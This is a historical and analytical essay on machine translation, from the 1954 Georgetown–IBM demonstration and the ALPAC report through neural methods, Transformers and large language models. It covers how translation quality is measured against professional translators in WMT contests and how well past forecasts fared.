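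These systems did badly on long sentences because they had to fit every sentence, whether five words or fifty, into a list of the same length. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved much of this problem in 2014 with attention. Their encoder keeps a separate list for every source word. Before writing each new word, the decoder weights each list by its relevance at that point, then works from the weighted average. When writing "house", for example, it gives most of the weight to the list for *maison*.

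The change was then very quick. Christopher Manning, a linguist at Stanford, wrote in 2015 that deep learning had hit the main language-processing conferences like a tsunami. That year's WMT translation contest had one purely neural entry, according to Koehn, and statistical systems still led overall. A year later a neural system won in almost every language pair. In September 2016 Google began moving its public service to a neural system with attention, after human raters found about 60% fewer errors on average in its translations of simple sentences than in those of the system it replaced.

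### The Transformer and large language models

Attention improved translation quality, but the networks still had to read a sentence in order. The calculation for the tenth word could not start until the ninth was done. This was slow, because the graphics chips that run neural networks are fast only when they do thousands of calculations at once. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the ordered reading in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their network, the Transformer, computes weights between all the words at the same time and uses extra numbers to mark each word's position. It could therefore learn from far more text in the same time. The Transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU for English into German, more than two points above the previous best, and training it for English into French took three and a half days on eight chips.

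"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer as a translation model and tested it mainly on that task. Large language models use the same kind of network, trained on general text. Web text includes some translations, such as a news story that quotes a French politician and then gives the English. To predict such passages well, a model has to learn something about translation. A user can then have it translate a sentence by first showing it a few others with their translations.

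In 2019 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-2 could translate between English and French, though very badly. It scored 5 BLEU into French and 11.5 into English. They found this surprising because they had removed pages in other languages from the training text, and only about ten megabytes of French remained. In late 2022 David Vilar and colleagues at Google judged the translations of a much larger model, PaLM, impressive but still behind those of the best dedicated systems.

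The WMT organisers included GPT-4 in their 2023 tests. It was among the best systems in several language pairs, and they subtitled their report "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". The following year the company Unbabel won eight of the eleven language pairs with a large language model it had trained further on translation. Dedicated translation models remained, but the strongest entries now started from a model trained on general text. Google also used a large language model in 2024 to add 110 languages to its service.

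### How long each method took

| Method | Idea published | First strong result | General use | Idea to result | Result to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical translation | 1949 | 1988 | 2007 | 39 years | 19 years |
| Neural encoder and decoder | 1997 | 2014 | 2016 | 17 years | 2 years |
| Attention | 2014 | 2014 | 2016 | under 1 year | 2 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | under 1 year | 3 years |
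| Large language models | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | 4 years | 1 year |

The 2020 date for the Transformer is when Google described a partial switch to it in its public service, but most WMT entrants were using the design by 2018. Several other dates are open to dispute. Statistical translation would be dated after 1993 if a strong result had to beat Systran, and the neural idea would be dated to 1987 if Allen's experiment counted.

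The delay before a strong result has varied from almost nothing to 39 years, too widely to help predict the next one. The delay between a strong result and general use has been steadier, at one to three years for everything since 2014. Someone who follows the yearly contests therefore gets a little warning of what the public will soon be using.

### What experts expected beforehand

Twenty years before IBM's papers, the prevailing opinion was that statistics had nothing to offer. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1969 called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion, and says that most experts in language processing and artificial intelligence agreed. In the mid-1980s they expected the next advance to come from artificial intelligence programs with stores of knowledge about the world. Somers calls this the conventional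 wisdom and cites Hutchins's 1986 history as typical.

Nagao came closest to foreseeing statistical translation. In 1984 he proposed translating a sentence by analogy with stored examples of earlier translations, and he told Way that he had thought this might replace rules. He was right that computers would learn from translated text, but he did not foresee that they would use probabilities to do it.

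The Pittsburgh panel of 1988 is an unusually direct test of forecasting, because its members had to say "honestly" where machine translation would be in twenty years. Somers predicted investment in dictionaries and better software for correcting the computer's drafts. Both happened, and Hutchins writes that integrated software of this kind revolutionised translators' use of computers in the 1990s. But Somers did not foresee the dominance of statistical translation by 2008, although Brown presented the method on the same panel. That year, *can be aptly compared with challenges* (2008), a blog post on language processing, described statistical translation as arguably the area making the most remarkable progress.

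Neural translation was no better anticipated. In the mid-1990s, twenty years before Google switched to it, specialists were still arguing over the previous change. Knoblock (1996) describes a field divided among researchers who wanted large knowledge bases, those who wanted to train on translated text, and those who combined the two. A panel on the next steps, which included Carlson, Carbonell and colleagues (1996), considered the internet, statistical and other automated techniques, and the hard problems of meaning. The Spanish papers on neural translation appeared a year later.

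In 2009, five years before the strong result, Jelinek observed that statistics was clearly dominant and joked that students could join the field without worrying about having to change fields in mid-career. Way thought linguistics was the main thing missing, and welcomed new systems that added grammar to the statistics. In 2014, the best paper prize at the main conference in computational linguistics still went to a team that had put a neural network inside a statistical system. In 2015, in the essay that compared deep learning to a tsunami, Manning wrote that it had not yet cut errors in language processing as dramatically as it had in speech and vision. Within about a year, it had made cuts that dramatic in translation.

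No one could have described the 2017 Transformer twenty years ahead, or even five, since attention was new in 2014. Its purpose was easier to see, because several teams were already trying to avoid reading text word by word. DeepMind published a translation network that did so in 2016, and Facebook published another in May 2017. GPT-3 could already translate passably into English in 2020, three years before GPT-4 competed with the best systems. But as late as 2021 the most successful entrant at WMT was Facebook, with a multilingual network it had built specially for translation.

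### Whether the ideas were visible or the results surprising

The table can support the view that breakthroughs are visible for decades and only their worth is unknown. Statistical and neural translation fit this view well. The COLING reviewer of 1988 complained that IBM's idea was old, and researchers in the 1990s could read about neural translation in conference proceedings. MacIntyre's argument hardly applies to either case, because forecasters could already use the concept.

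The missing inputs were also partly predictable. Brown and Mercer estimate that the price of computing fell 35 to 40% a year from the 1960s to 2013. At that rate, a calculation became about 1,500 to 6,000 times cheaper in the 17 years from 1997 to 2014. Someone could have worked this out in 1997, but nobody then knew whether neural translation needed a thousand times as much computing, or a million times, or would fail at any scale.

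Speech recognition twice gave a further clue. IBM's group had statistical methods working there well before it tried them on translation, and in 2012 four leading research groups jointly reported that neural networks were beating older methods of recognising speech. Brown and Jelinek therefore had evidence from a similar problem in 1988, though most of the linguists in the audience did not think it was similar.

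Knowing that an idea exists does little to help a forecaster who has to choose among many. Weaver proposed four and preferred the one based on a universal form of language. Teams in Cambridge, Milan, Leningrad, Grenoble and the Netherlands worked on versions of it, and by the mid-1970s the Grenoble group and another in Texas had run into serious difficulties. In the 1980s, knowledge-based translation had more support than statistical methods. A forecaster who gave equal weight to every published idea would have given the right one only a small probability. The later methods could not have been on the list, because nobody had published attention, the Transformer or translation by language model twenty years before they came into use.

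On balance, the record suggests that breakthroughs in translation are hard to foresee twenty years ahead, although experts were surprised much more by which method succeeded than by the fact that one did. Somers in 1988 and Way in 2009 both expected translation to improve, and it did, but through methods other than the ones they had in mind.

Hindsight makes later ideas look more visible in Weaver's memorandum than they were. He made several vague proposals, and it is easy to match some of them to whatever came later. His window of neighbouring words resembles attention. He can seem to have foreseen neural translation because he cited a theorem from McCulloch and Pitts about networks of idealised nerve cells, but he cited it to show that machines can reason logically, and he said nothing there about learning from examples. His common basement resembles a result from 2016, when Google researchers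 trained one network on many languages and suggested that it had formed something like a universal representation. But Weaver expected the basement to take a huge amount of work on the logical structure of languages.

The choice of what to count matters as much. If all the neural methods count as one breakthrough, the idea dates from 1997 or earlier and took nearly two decades to come into general use, so it looks foreseeable. If the encoder and decoder, attention, the Transformer and language models count separately, there are four breakthroughs, three of which came into general use within five years of publication, and these look like surprises. Neither count is wrong, but people will be tempted to choose the one that fits what they already believe about whether breakthroughs can be foreseen.

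The surviving stories are also a biased sample. Brown kept the COLING review on his office wall for many years after leaving the field, and it has become one of the best-known documents in the history of machine translation. A researcher whose idea failed has little reason to display a bad review. Reviewers who rightly dismissed an idea have mostly been forgotten, so the anecdotes make experts look worse at judging new methods than they probably are.

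## Tests of machine translation against professional translators

Specialists have usually judged a new translation method by its test results, and the same results determine whether a forecast about translation has come true. These results depend heavily on who judges the translations and how much text the judges see.

### How researchers measure quality

The cheapest test uses a program that compares the computer's output with a reference, meaning a translation that a person made beforehand. The best-known program of this kind is BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002. It counts how many of the computer's single words, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and combines the four proportions:

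BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the proportion of matching single words, p₂ is the proportion of matching word pairs, and so on. BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference, and equals 1 when no penalty applies. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference translation is "The minister has resigned because of the scandal". If a system writes "The minister has not resigned because of the scandal", it matches 8 of 9 words, 6 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 three-word sequences and 2 of 6 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is about 60, although it reverses the meaning. "The minister stepped down over the scandal" is correct but scores 0, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers calculate BLEU over a whole set of texts, where such errors in scoring partly cancel out, but good translators who choose different words from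 the reference still get lower scores.

Newer measures such as xCOMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations to predict the rating a person would give. Some need no reference. They agree with human judges more often than BLEU does, but errors in a reference can distort their scores. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested this by deliberately damaging references, in some cases replacing a name with another of the same type, such as "Vicente Siso" with "Pablo Picasso". xCOMET then scored the same translation higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one in 27% of cases, and MetricX did so in 23%. In a ranking of nine translation systems, wrong names in the references reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

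Automatic scores also become less trustworthy when developers train their systems to raise them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked the WMT contest entries by automatic scores and warned of a related problem, that the ranking might favour systems that write many candidate translations and use an automatic measure to pick one. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers had used the automatic measure xCOMET in training, came first in that ranking for all but one language pair. Professional raters placed it much lower. For English into Egyptian Arabic they gave it 3.2 out of 100, while GPT-4.1, which had a much worse automatic rank, got 77.

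Human ratings are slower and more expensive. For years, researchers often asked crowd workers, people hired online who need not be translators, to score one sentence at a time from 0 to 100. In a newer method called MQM, professional translators mark each error as major or minor, and a formula turns the errors into a score. In Error Span Annotation, a cheaper version, raters mark the errors and then choose a score themselves.

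The results also depend on how much text the raters see. A computer that translates each sentence separately may turn *La ministre a reçu l'ambassadeur. Il lui a remis une lettre.* into "The minister received the ambassador. He gave him a letter." A rater who sees only the second sentence will find nothing wrong, because *lui* can mean "him" or "her", but one who also sees the first can tell from *la ministre* that the minister is a woman and that the translation should say "her".

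Whether human or machine translations score higher can depend on who rates them and how much of the text the raters see. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a team at Google had professional translators, who could see the whole document, rate leading entries from the 2020 WMT contest. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations and ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd workers.

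### Microsoft's claim of human parity in 2018

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's neural system was as good as professional translators on a standard set of news stories. They defined human parity in two ways. The first requires a bilingual person to judge a human translation and a machine translation to be of equal quality. The second requires that the scores of human and machine translations show no statistically significant difference over a whole test set.

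The second definition is easier to test, but a poor test makes parity easier to reach. Suppose raters really prefer the human translation 60% of the time, and a researcher collects only 20 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, the human translation has to win at least 15 of them for the difference to count as significant. That will happen only about one time in eight, so the researcher will usually announce parity when it does not exist.

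Microsoft collected far more ratings than that, from bilingual crowd workers who scored single sentences against the Chinese original. Its best system averaged 69.0 out of 100 and the professional translation 68.5. The system also scored significantly better than translations by non-professionals.

Microsoft published its translations, so other researchers could retest them. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the machine and human versions of single sentences and of whole articles. Some raters judged accuracy against the Chinese text, and others judged only how well the English read.

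| What the raters judged | Preferred the computer | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Microsoft's result held in the first row, where the difference was not statistically significant even with professional raters. It did not hold when the raters read whole articles or judged the quality of the English.

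Antonio Toral, Andy Way and two colleagues examined the test in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). About half of the "Chinese" sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for an earlier contest. Translated text tends to be simpler and more literal than original writing, which makes it easier for a computer to translate back. Raters scored the human translation clearly higher on sentences that Chinese journalists had written, but there was no significant difference on sentences first written in English. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling the human and computer versions apart. The paper also criticises other companies' claims from those years, such as the software firm SDL's statement that it had "cracked" Russian-to-English translation.

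Several of these critics co-wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which advises researchers to use professional raters, whole documents and texts originally written in the source language. It also advises them to rate fluency as well as accuracy, and not to edit the human translations heavily for style.

The WMT organisers reported in 2019 that some systems equalled or beat human translators in three language directions. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral repeated the evaluation with more context and better-qualified raters. He rejected every claim except that of parity from English into German.

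### WMT results since 2024

WMT's MQM evaluations include the human reference among the machine entries without telling the raters, so its rank shows how computers compare with people. According to Kim and colleagues, the human version came first in five of the six language pairs they could check from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. Only English into German appears in all three years. For that pair, the two human translations ranked first and third of 16 entries in 2022, the single one ranked first of 13 in 2023, and the two in 2024 ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

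The organisers made the 2025 contest harder by using whole documents and, for news, social media and speech, choosing the ones that a program had predicted would be hardest to translate (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Professional translators rated the results in 16 language pairs, 15 of which had a human translation for comparison. The best computer system scored higher than the human translation in nine of those 15 pairs, level with it in one (English into Korean) and lower in five.

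| Language pair | Best computer score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because each language had its own raters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the best or joint best computer system in 14 of the 16 language pairs. The top system in each language often scored below 90 on individual passages, although at least one system scored above 90 on most passages.

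The raters disagreed a great deal in some languages. When all the English–Chinese raters scored the same passages, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging hundreds of ratings removes much of this noise, so the lead over the human translator is probably real, though Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect the raters' preference for a certain style.

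The quality of the human translations is a more serious problem. Professionals produced them, but without the rounds of editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation goes through. Kim and colleagues report that raters found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair. In an interview summarised by Slator, a news service for the translation industry, Tom Kocmi said that the translators work while tired and short of time, and are not allowed to start from a computer's draft. He called claims of human parity unreliable. The 2025 results therefore show that computers often beat one professional's ordinary first draft, which is impressive, but a publisher would compare the computers' translations with a finished book.

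The 2026 contest included translations that people wrote from scratch and computer drafts that people had corrected. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), the REBEAL team used a language model to rank the entries. The corrected drafts came first or second in every language pair they entered, with an average rank of 1.3, while the translations from scratch averaged 13.3. The team could not tell whether the corrected drafts were better or whether the model favored text that stays close to the structure of the original, and left the question to the official human ratings. If those ratings agree with the model's ranking, the best translations in 2026 are still partly human work.

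The 2026 contest will be difficult to compare with earlier years. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* gives the organisers' report the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". In a contrastive evaluation, raters see several translations of a text together, so they may notice an omission that they would have missed in a single version. The contest also changed its languages, and WMT (2026) lists Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh among the additions. A human translator's rank could therefore rise or fall because of the rating method or the mix of languages.

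### Languages with little text

Machine translation did better in some less widely written languages than a forecaster might have guessed. In 2025 Gemini scored 94.9 from English into Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak in India and Nepal, against 92.6 for the human translator. Bhojpuri's close relation to Hindi probably helped. In Icelandic, which has only a few hundred thousand speakers but a long written tradition, the best system scored ten points below the human translator.

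In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini came first with 9.8 out of 100 and the human translator second with 9.6. Gemini's higher score does not show human parity in any useful sense. A professional translation that scores under 10 suggests that something was wrong with the translation, the raters or their instructions, and the Maasai raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.17. Automatic measures do not solve the problem, since the WMT organisers did not trust them for Maasai or Bhojpuri either.

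### Fiction, law and medicine

Kocmi and colleagues were surprised that fiction scored higher than any other type of text in 2025. The best systems reached 98.3 out of 100 for English into Chinese and 98.6 for English into Serbian. But all the English fiction came from two chapters of one amateur story on a fan-fiction site, and the organisers selected the news texts for difficulty but not the story. Marking errors is also a poor way to judge fiction, because a translation with no mistakes can still lose the author's voice.

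Translators give examples of what such a test might miss. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone, who cites Daniel Hahn on the French question *T'es fatigué, toi?* "Are you tired?" is accurate, but the French also shows that the person is male, and in the novel Hahn was translating, it marked the moment when two characters stopped addressing each other formally. English has no direct way to convey either. These examples are arguments from experience and can't replace a blind comparison. The 2046 short-story forecast requires such a comparison with experienced literary translators, and the 2025 contest does not come close to settling it.

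WMT is even less useful for assessing translations of legal and medical texts, because the organisers choose subjects that raters can judge without specialist knowledge. Specialist translation requires exact terms. The German for parental custody, for example, is *elterliche Sorge* in German law but *Obsorge* in Austrian law, so a fluent translation can use the wrong one. In a 2026 contest on scientific texts in English and Turkish, systems had an expert glossary to follow. According to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), a small model trained for the task did better than GPT-5.2, but all the models were well behind human experts at following the terminology.

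Average scores are also the wrong measure for judging whether a computer can translate prescriptions unsupervised. A patient leaflet with 200 excellent sentences and one missing "not" would score very well, but a hospital could not safely hand it out. Researchers would have to compare the number of dangerous errors the computer makes with the number medical translators make.

### Live speech and translating earphones

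Speech got the lowest scores in the 2025 contest. The organisers gave competitors YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds with automatic transcripts. From English into Estonian, the best system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the low speech scores at least partly to errors in the transcripts.

Competitors had the whole clip before they began to translate, whereas a live interpreter has to start before the speaker has finished. Someone interpreting the German sentence *Ich habe den Vertrag gestern nicht unterschrieben* hears "I have the contract yesterday" before learning that the speaker did not sign it. A computer can wait for more of the sentence, which delays the listener, or guess and sometimes have to correct its translation. A live test therefore has to measure both delay and accuracy. The programme published by Machine Translate also includes a paper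 by Dongpeng Pan and Kilian Seeber that compares machine and human simultaneous interpreting, and another on how far behind the speaker a system should stay.

Google released earphones with a translation feature in 2017, and Apple added live translation to its AirPods in 2025. A fair test would compare them with professional interpreters on the same real conversations, recorded in noisy places, with ordinary accents and people interrupting one another. The WMT figures are for recorded clips, so they are weak evidence about how well earphones work, though there is no obvious reason why live conversation would be easier. Many people may find the earphones useful long before the earphones match a professional, as with the rough written translations of the 1970s.

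### What companies claim

Some evidence comes from companies that sell translation. RWS (2026), a British firm, states that its Language Weaver Pro "outperformed competitors" in tests with human and automatic scoring. Its press release gives no scores and does not name the competitors, so readers cannot use it to check the claim. Localazy (2026), which sells translation software, summarizes a 2025 report by Intento, another company in the business. According to Localazy, Intento's reviewers often could not tell AI output from human translation, and often preferred it. That is plausible for the strongest language pairs, since WMT's raters preferred the computer's translations in several of them, but it does not show how well the same systems would translate Icelandic.

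RWS also published a benchmark of 70 models in 30 languages, described in *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026). In one part, a model judges whether a tricky sentence is correct, so guessing scores about 50%. GPT-5.5, the best translator in the benchmark, scored lower than that in Fijian. RWS also reports that translation quality in languages with little text has roughly doubled across the models it tested. It measures quality by having a model translate an English sentence into another language and back. This needs no human translator, but a model that left the English sentence unchanged could return a perfect copy. The doubling is encouraging, but ratings from independent readers of Fijian would be better evidence.

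### Scoring a forecast of human parity

Suppose someone predicted in 2015 that computers would translate "as well as a human" by 2025. By Kocmi and colleagues' ratings, the prediction was right for English into Russian and wrong for English into Icelandic. It was right for most of the languages they tested if "a human" means a professional working quickly and alone. Their results do not show whether computers match an edited and published translation, or an interpreter at a trial, a much harder standard that the forecaster might have meant. An enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore use fair tests and reach opposite verdicts.

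The forecaster has to set the resolution criteria beforehand, including the standard of the human translation, because choosing the test afterwards would decide the result. Even then the test may become unsuitable, as the WMT organisers found when systems improved and they had to look for harder texts.

A precise question can also be settled long before the broader argument ends. In 2017 Metaculus asked its users when computers would match professional translators on a "word accuracy score". The median forecast of 160 people was January 2021. The site judged that it happened on 2 October 2018, less than two months after Läubli and colleagues reported that professional translators, reading whole articles, still preferred the human version.

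## Forecasts about machine translation since 1954 and what became of them

The Metaculus question about professional translators had a rule for settling it, so the site could announce a result. Hardly any of the best-known forecasts about machine translation had such a rule, and many had no date. Some forecasters promised that computers would soon translate well, while others said this would take a very long time or never happen. The original statements on both sides were often more careful than the versions repeated later.

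### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in English letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions within seconds. One was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page. Léon Dostert, who had set up the interpreting system at the Nuremberg trials and now ran the language institute at Georgetown University, was behind the demonstration. Hutchins (2004) recounts in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that Dostert went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic, came back an enthusiast, and decided that the field needed a practical experiment.

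The program had a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately, and six rules. The rules could choose between two English equivalents or reverse the order of two neighbouring items. For example, *ugla* means "of the angle". The dictionary gave the stem *ugl-* two meanings, "coal" and "angle", and a code on the stem made the program check the ending. It chose "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. A code on the ending then made the program print "of" and move it in front of "angle".

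The Russian words for angle and coal are different words with different endings, so the spelling had already determined the meaning, although the program appears to work it out from context. No dictionary entry had more than two translations, and no rule used anything beyond the next item. None of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. Most were about organic chemistry, and Hutchins judges that the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns with a larger dictionary. The reporters were more impressed by about twenty sentences on other subjects, such as law and military affairs. The Georgetown linguist Paul Garvin had designed dictionary entries and codes specifically for those sentences.

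*The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins 1994) reprints the newspaper reports. According to the Christian Science Monitor, Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" (1957 to 1959), electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be "an accomplished fact". He also said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other, and he compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM said the company would design a machine specially for translation, which should be ready in three to five years.

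The New York Herald Tribune added a projection, possibly not in Dostert's own words, that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words. That is one rule for every 200 words, while the demonstration had one for about every 40 items, so rules would have had to carry over to new words far better than they had in the experiment. The Georgetown team got money for further work in 1956, spent a few months examining the 1954 coding, and abandoned it.

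Nothing like Dostert's forecast had come true by January 1959. The next month, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called fully automatic, high-quality translation an unreasonable goal in *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (Bar-Hillel, 1959), written for the US Office of Naval Research. In 1962 the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output, but people had to correct it, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. IBM did build its special-purpose equipment, and the US Air Force had a version fully working by February 1964. That summer it was translating about 100,000 Russian words a day into English for people to correct.

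Dostert had forecast translation of several languages, and a year after the demonstration he claimed it had shown that the text didn't need editing before or after translation. His forecast could be called only five years out if corrected output from one language counts as "an accomplished fact".

### Promises from 1956 to 2000

Other promises were vaguer. *Talking to Strangers* (Silberman, 2000), a *Wired* article, reports that a scientist at the University of Michigan told the Associated Press in about 1956 that machine translation would be achieved "within a generation". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the forecast fell due between 1981 and 1986. By then the Canadian weather service and the European Commission were using machine translation, but neither had a system that could translate whatever text it was given well enough to publish. The University of Michigan's own project had ended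 in 1962.

Émile Delavenay wrote in *An Introduction to Machine Translation* (1960) that the translating machine was "now on our doorstep". If he meant that it would arrive within a few years, he was wrong. He thought the only possible reply to the question of whether it would translate poetry was "why not?" That reply can't turn out wrong, because it only shifts the burden of proof to those who think it impossible.

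In 1998 Business Week reported that AT&T and a Japanese research institute expected to have a prototype telephone that translated between Japanese and English by the end of 1999. In January 2000 President Clinton told Congress that researchers would "soon" produce devices that could translate as fast as a person speaks. Four months later Silberman asked where the translating telephones were.

### What the translation industry expected in 2016

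In 2016 TAUS, an organisation for the translation industry, planned a debate on when computers would translate better than people, and collected some opinions beforehand in TAUS's *The Future Does Not Need Translators*:

- Jaap van der Meer, its founder, found it conceivable that this would happen within ten to twenty years, probably by degrees.
- Alex Waibel, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Karlsruhe, believed that "super-human performance depending on use-case" would be possible in a decade or two.
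- Khalil Sima'an, of the University of Amsterdam, expected computers to do most standard translation in less than two decades, for a good number of the economically dominant language pairs. High-end literature and poetry might stay with a few gifted people for some time.
- Marcello Federico, who led a translation research group in Trento, asked when computers would manage high-quality translation from German into Turkish and answered, "Who knows!"

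The article also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast in 2011 that machine translation would be good enough by 2029 to replace most human translators.

Most of these forecasts fall due between 2026 and 2036, so it is too early to score them. Waibel's is already true in one sense, since computers outscored professionals' first drafts in several languages in the 2025 WMT contest. However, he qualified it with "depending on use-case", so a single use is enough to make it true. Sima'an took more of a risk by naming a kind of work, a group of languages and a deadline. His forecast could be scored in 2036 if the judges first agreed on what counts as standard translation and which languages are dominant.

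Federico refused to name a date because he thought that success on one task, such as translating French technical manuals, does not show how much closer anyone has come to solving translation in general. Dostert had inferred general progress from six rules and a few dozen sentences.

### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, made the best-known argument that computers would not translate well. In his example, a child called John is looking for his toy box. He finds it, and the text continues, "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure for small children. A translator into French has to choose between them. Any reader of English knows at once which is meant, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would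 enable a computer to work it out.

Bar-Hillel argued that neither grammar nor the surrounding text settles which meaning of "pen" is intended. Both meanings are nouns that fit after "in the", and the story does not give the size of a toy box. Weaver had supposed in 1949 that enough words on either side would fix the meaning of any word, but Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for an intelligent reader. Here, the reader knows that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, and uses that knowledge without noticing.

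His colleagues usually answered that someone could give the computer this knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical", because people know endlessly many facts. For example, a person who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five and fewer than nine. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

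He also warned against judging progress by the number of choices a program had eliminated. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible renderings if most of the words had two or more English equivalents. A program that settled sixteen words and left three options for each of the other four would cut that to 81. It would seem to have done nearly all the work, but the hardest fifth of the words would still be undecided. He expected a few per cent of the problem to remain "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

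Bar-Hillel's mildest forecast was that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not come in the foreseeable future. His claim about every imaginable program was much stronger. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further still, saying that the quality of machine translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". Yet he also reported a feeling that the field would not get out of its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach", which implies that a radical change might get it out. He mentioned using machines that learn, but called speculation about them premature at best.

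In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that high-quality translation by people and computers together was commercially attainable in the near future. By 1962 he thought that no such partnership was yet economical.

### The ALPAC report of 1966

ALPAC, the committee that advised the US government sponsors, concluded from measurements of existing systems that there was no predictable prospect of useful machine translation. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) describes the main experiment. John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, took six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by computers, and had 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian rate how intelligible 144 sentences were on a scale from 1 to 9. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the computer translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73.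 A rating of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". A second group, who knew Russian, ranked the translations in much the same order.

In another test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. In samples the committee printed, one system, essentially Georgetown's, had translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" and left the word for rats in Russian.

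The committee gave almost as much weight to demand. A government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It charged $16 per thousand English words, while the Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words. Bar-Hillel had made a related point in 1962 about the time wasted by poor translations. He supposed that a human translation of a page cost £2, and that a reader needed six minutes for it but twelve for the machine's version. At £1 an hour, each reader of the machine's version lost time worth a tenth of a pound, so the human translation would have paid for itself after 20 readers even if the machine's had been free. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, reports that the committee also arrived at 20 readers.

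Both calculations were sound for a journal article that many scientists wanted. They left out pages that only one person wants to read and nobody would pay to have translated, and much of the later use of machine translation was for such pages. Hutchins similarly criticizes ALPAC for considering only the US government's need for Russian texts.

The committee was more careful about the prospects of machine translation than the report's reputation suggests. It wrote that nobody could guarantee that machine translation would not arrive suddenly, but thought this very unlikely. It also printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but thought it "anybody's guess how soon" researchers would get the knowledge they needed. Yngve's forecast has held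 up better than almost any other from the period, although he took little risk by giving no date. The committee was also right to recommend computer aids for translators. It praised a system in Luxembourg that searched earlier texts for the sentence closest to the one a translator was working on, and translators later came to rely on such software.

The report ended substantial US government funding for about twenty years, according to Hutchins. He adds that the effect is easy to exaggerate. The projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had already ended, and Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at Texas until 1975. The committee had also asked for continued support for computational linguistics as a science.

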